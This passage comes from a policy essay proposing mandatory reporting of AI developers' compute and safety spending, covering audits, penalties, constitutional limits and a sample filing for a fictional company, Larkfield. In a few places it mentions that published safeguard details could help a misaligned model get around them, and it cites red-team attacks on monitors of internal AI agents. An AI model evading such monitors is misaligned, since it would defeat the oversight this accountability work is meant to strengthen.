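A year later, the variance report would compare the plan with the outcome and explain any gap of more than 20 percent. The explanation would have to state where the compute went and when the company expected to finish any delayed work. PG&E refused to give its regulator the equivalent information. A company could miss its plan without committing a violation as long as it explained the gap, so it would have less reason to set a very low target. It might still set one to avoid awkward explanations, but the plan would appear beside last year's actual figures, which would make a planned cut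 obvious.

The full report would be due on 1 March. Developers would also file a short, unaudited table 30 days after each quarter, so that officials aren't working from figures more than a year old.

### What the public sees

Charnock and colleagues write that if a developer publishes how it uses its models internally, competitors could work out its research strategy. They might also speed up their own research if they saw the developer shift compute into internal research. Details of the developer's safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around them. The paper suggests publishing summaries, delaying sensitive details, and giving the rest to regulators or to outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements.

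On that basis, the public would get the past year's totals for each use of compute and each safety category, along with the explanations for large gaps. Only the regulator would get the forward plan, the quarterly tables and the breakdown by project. Each year's plan would become public once the year was over, alongside what the company actually did.

The trade-secret objection is weak for yearly totals, because they are already out of date when they appear and Anthropic published its compute spending to sell shares. A developer could still ask to redact a particular figure, but it should have to explain the specific harm that publishing it would cause. The FRONTIER Act has a useful procedure for redactions in its independent assessments. Officials who think a redaction goes too far can ask for a review, and the Under Secretary, who may read the full text in private, has 30 days to decide.

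If legislators still thought the totals too sensitive, companies could publish them as an index, with the first year set at 100. Readers could combine the index with the safety share to tell whether safety compute had grown or shrunk, but they couldn't compare Larkfield's safety compute with a competitor's.

Security is a better reason for caution, because spies would want a regulator's files. The bill limits access to incident and risk reports to officials who specifically need them. It also lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and make them read documents on the premises. A spending report doesn't need model weights, code or the location of a data centre, so the regulator shouldn't collect them for this purpose.

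### Who checks the figures

Larkfield's finance director would sign the attestation for the totals. The head of safety would separately certify that the safety teams had received the resources listed, or state where they hadn't. OpenAI's Superalignment team had no formal way to record a shortfall. The second signature would give safety teams one, although a company could still choose a head of safety who was unlikely to object.

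An auditor would then check the totals against cloud bills, chip purchases and the company's financial accounts. National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) similarly advises public companies subject to a California law on greenhouse gas emissions to make sure the figures they report to the state match their filings with the securities regulator. The safety categories need a different check, because no outside record shows what a workload was for. The auditor could draw a random sample of the jobs labelled as safety and ask the engineers what each one did. If 12 of 400 turned out not to be safety work, the error rate among all jobs with that label would probably be between 2 and 5 percent.

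The FRONTIER Act already requires a yearly audit, but the audit covers whether a developer followed its own safety framework, not what it spent. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. However, the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose another the next year. With only five to ten large developers, an auditor could hardly afford to lose one as a client, which puts pressure on it to please them. The regulator could remove that pressure by assigning auditors from a licensed list and collecting the fee itself. American accounting law also protects auditors' independence by barring them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and by requiring the partner in charge to hand over after five years.

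The bill also protects the assessors of the largest developers from lawsuits if a catastrophic risk they assessed causes harm, except for deaths or serious injuries that result from their wilful misconduct. Perhaps few firms would take the work without some protection. But an assessor that risks only its licence has less reason to check thoroughly, so a duty to report spending should at least leave auditors liable for carelessly approving false figures.

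Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company for weeks or months, can find problems that an audit of records can't. Charnock and colleagues give the example of David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An auditor would have recorded what those systems cost but probably learned nothing about their vulnerabilities. A law could give embedded evaluators read access to the log of workloads and the right to report problems to the regulator without the company's approval.

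Employees will often be the first to know that a developer's report is false. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act included whistleblower protections, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Such protections should extend beyond safety staff, because the person who notices a relabelled training run may be an accountant or a cluster engineer. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. A similar reward could matter at an AI company, where an employee who speaks up may be risking shares worth millions.

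All of this works only if the regulator can understand the reports. MeriTalk notes that the same draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Reviewing ten filings a year would need only a fraction of that. Even a team of 50 people costing $300,000 each would come to $15 million, which developers' fees could cover. Finding people who understand the figures would be harder than funding them. Even a well-staffed regulator could decide not to act, so the penalties should depend as little as possible on its initiative.

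### What silence is worth

A company that compares the cost of filing with the cost of staying silent will care about the expected fine:

expected fine = chance of a fine × amount

Suppose Larkfield's revenue is $50 billion, and that it could save $20 million a year by keeping no records and filing nothing. The table shows how three maximum fines would affect the company. The last column gives the chance of a fine at which the expected fine would equal the saving.

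| Maximum fine | Amount | Share of revenue | Expected fine at a 10% chance | Chance that cancels a $20m gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single $1m fine | $1m | 0.002% | $0.1m | None is high enough |
| $1m a day for a year | $365m | 0.73% | $36.5m | 5.5% |
| 3% of turnover | $1.5bn | 3% | $150m | 1.3% |

Even if Larkfield were certain to pay the single fine, it would come out $19 million ahead. A 10 percent chance of either the daily fine or the turnover fine would deter it, provided that its only motive was to save money on records. But if it was hiding a collapse in its safety work, and disclosure would cost it 0.4 percent of its sales, or $200 million, the daily fine would need a 55 percent chance of being imposed to deter it, and the turnover fine a 13 percent chance.

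Missing reports and false ones therefore need different penalties. A missing report is easy to spot, so a fine can be almost certain if no official has to decide whether to impose it. The Federal Election Commission has worked roughly this way since 2000, using a published schedule to set fines for late campaign-finance reports. Under the model duty, a late developer would owe 0.002 percent of its yearly revenue or AI spending, whichever was higher, for each day after the deadline. For Larkfield that is $1 million a day, which would equal the $20 million saving after 20 days. A company with $1 billion in revenue and lower AI spending would owe $20,000 a day. Either company could appeal afterwards, for example if the regulator's website had failed.

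False figures are much harder to detect than late reports, so a fine tied to turnover makes more sense for them. The regulator would probably have to prove its case in court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission can't fine someone for fraud without offering them a jury trial. A late fee requires no proof of deceit and should be easier to defend.

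A law can also back up fines with a ban on operating. The FRONTIER Act forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. At $10,000 a day, the fine for ignoring this comes to $3.65 million a year, which Larkfield might regard as a small cost of doing business. The ban has force only because the Attorney General can ask a court to order compliance. But a judge might hesitate to shut down a service that hospitals and businesses depend on because the developer hasn't filed a disclosure statement. A narrower ban on starting new frontier training runs or releasing new models would be more credible and would mainly affect the company.

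A public list of companies that haven't filed would be more useful than the bill's list of those that have, and the capacity declarations would make it possible to compile one. The regulator would have to publish this list the day after the deadline. Investors could act on it, and government agencies could refuse to buy from the companies on it.

Letting a second body enforce the duty guards against a regulator that does nothing. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that California's law on AI training data has no enforcement provision, so enforcement depends on whether the state's attorney general chooses to use a general unfair competition law. The FRONTIER Act does better by letting states sue too, but it pauses a state's case, and the pause could last as long as a slow federal case. The Clean Water Act shows a way to avoid this problem. It lets citizens sue a polluter after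 giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already diligently pursuing its own case. Lawmakers could give state attorneys general the same right against a developer that doesn't file.

### What the Constitution allows

The First Amendment limits the American government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and it protects companies too. Courts are most lenient when the government requires a company to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about its product or service. For other required commercial disclosures, they usually ask whether the rule directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. Rules that compel noncommercial speech generally face strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive, which requires a rule to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

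The wording that a disclosure law requires can make part of it unconstitutional, as the conflict-minerals case shows. A 2010 law made listed companies investigate whether certain minerals in their products had financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some then had to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In 2014, and again in 2015, the federal appeals court in Washington held that this statement violated the First Amendment because it made a company accept moral blame for the war. The court left the duty to investigate and file a report in place. By the same reasoning, a law could require Larkfield to report how many chip-hours it used for alignment research, but should not make it declare itself "not adequately invested in safety".

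In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the owner of the social network X challenged a California law that made large platforms report to the attorney general on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. A trial judge declined to block the law, and X Corp. appealed with a supporting brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024), a digital-rights group. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, sided with the company because it found that the reports would make companies express opinions on contested political subjects. California later agreed not to enforce that part of the law. The reports went to the attorney general first, so a reporting duty isn't lawful just because the reports go to the government.

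The first major test for AI concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of the datasets they train on. xAI asked a federal court to block the law, and the judge refused in March 2026. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could win later, for example by showing that the summaries are of little use to consumers.

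xAI's trade-secret argument failed because it was too general. The company hadn't shown what was special about its own datasets, and Mondaq observes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. At a hearing on 18 November, the Ninth Circuit's judges seemed sceptical of xAI's appeal, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. The court had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. In Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, a free-speech group argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

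A Ninth Circuit ruling on two California climate reporting laws may be even more relevant to compute. The ruling, issued on 9 November 2026, let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026). The court found that the state probably couldn't make them report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change. For the risk reports, companies would have had to make predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject, and the court thought the state could have encouraged voluntary reports instead.

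Larkfield's past compute and spending closely resemble a company's emissions from its own operations, so a duty to report them publicly would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge. The forward plan is riskier because it is a prediction, even though it contains numbers rather than political opinions. Giving it to the regulator in confidence should help, though in 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities disclose their major donors to the state in confidence. The plan should therefore state only intended amounts, without discussing what level of safety spending is right.

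Careful drafting and good evidence can help a reporting law survive a court challenge. The climate case has gone back to a trial judge, who will decide whether the emissions law can stand without the part on suppliers and customers. Morrison Foerster warns that California may lose the whole law if the judge decides it can't. A severability clause, which tells courts to keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part, would give the duty to report compute figures some protection if a court struck down the forward plan requirement. The higher court rejected California's argument that the emissions law would prevent misleading claims, because the state hadn't shown that companies routinely made them. A legislature should therefore put on record how AI developers' voluntary disclosures have shrunk and how hard OpenAI's 20 percent pledge was to check.

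Publishing a trade secret can also count as taking property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker had a claim over data it submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not over data it submitted after the law allowed disclosure. The model duty should therefore specify from the start which lines will become public. It should also apply only to future years, since Mondaq notes that covering older AI systems may be a weakness of AB 2013.

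These rulings on AI and climate disclosure are all preliminary, and other appeals courts may disagree with the Ninth Circuit.

### Spending or results

Some would rather have developers report how safe their models are than how much they spend. A regulator that knew how often Larkfield's monitors caught a misbehaving agent would hardly need to know what the monitors cost. Charnock and colleagues' list of disclosures leans towards safety rather than spending. It includes how a developer has stress-tested its safeguards, how its models score on tests for misalignment, and what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews.

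This view is persuasive for monitoring and testing, where a company can measure results within weeks. It is less persuasive for alignment research, which may take years to produce results and may be most valuable for models that don't exist yet. Test scores can also become uninformative when the best models all score close to the maximum, and Charnock and colleagues note that some benchmarks of AI research ability may be nearing that point. A company that reports only results can choose easier tests, or train its models to pass them.

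Spending figures are more useful alongside measured results. If Larkfield halved its monitoring spending and still caught 92 percent of planted attacks, it probably found a better method, but if the rate fell to 60 percent, it probably cut too much. The model duty would therefore require one measured result alongside the spending lines for monitoring and testing. For alignment research, it would require only a list of the projects the company started, finished or dropped.

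### A sample filing

Larkfield files its report for 2029 on 1 March 2030. It controlled 500,000 chips throughout the year.

| Use of compute in 2029 | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training | 2,800m | 63.9% |
| Serving customers | 1,400m | 32.0% |
| Idle or unassigned | 180m | 4.1% |
| Total (500,000 chips × 8,760 hours) | 4,380m | 100% |

Its largest training run used 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, or 216 million chip-hours, about 8 percent of its research compute. AI agents used 900 million of the research chip-hours.

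The safety schedule compares the year with the plan that Larkfield gave the regulator in March 2029. The costs include staff.

| Safety category | Planned chip-hours | Used | Gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability | 60m | 40m | −33% | $300m |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 28m | 30m | +7% | $150m |
| Monitoring of research | 52m | 60m | +15% | $200m |
| Monitoring of customers' use | 100m | 140m | +40% | $400m |
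| Security of model weights | 10m | 10m | 0% | $450m |
| Behaviour training | 280m | 300m | +7% | $1,000m |

The headline safety share, which covers the first two lines, is 2.5 percent of research compute (70 million of 2,800 million chip-hours) and 4.5 percent of research spending ($450 million of $10 billion). Monitoring customers' use took 10 percent of the compute used to serve them.

Larkfield has to explain two differences from its plan. Alignment research used 20 million fewer chip-hours than planned. Of these, 12 million went to the largest training run, which overran, and 8 million went to serving customers because Larkfield hired 40 fewer researchers than it had intended. Two studies were delayed, and Larkfield expects to finish them by September 2030. Monitoring of customers' use exceeded the plan because customers ran far more agents than Larkfield had forecast.

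Larkfield reports that its monitors caught 184 of 200 attacks planted by an outside team, up from 178 of 200 the year before. It tested three models for dangerous capabilities and delayed the release of one. It started nine alignment projects, finished four and dropped one.

The finance director signs the totals. The head of safety also signs, but adds a note that the alignment team asked for the 12 million chip-hours back in August and didn't get them. The auditor checks 400 jobs labelled as safety, disagrees with 12 of the labels, and finds that the total matches Larkfield's chip records and cloud bills to within 2 percent.

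The forward plan goes only to the regulator. It allocates 75 million chip-hours to alignment research in 2030 and between 70 and 120 million in 2031.

If the law had required a single safety total that excluded behaviour training, Larkfield could have reported 280 million chip-hours against a planned 250 million. It would have appeared to exceed its plan by 12 percent, and nobody outside the company would have known that alignment research had lost a third of its compute.
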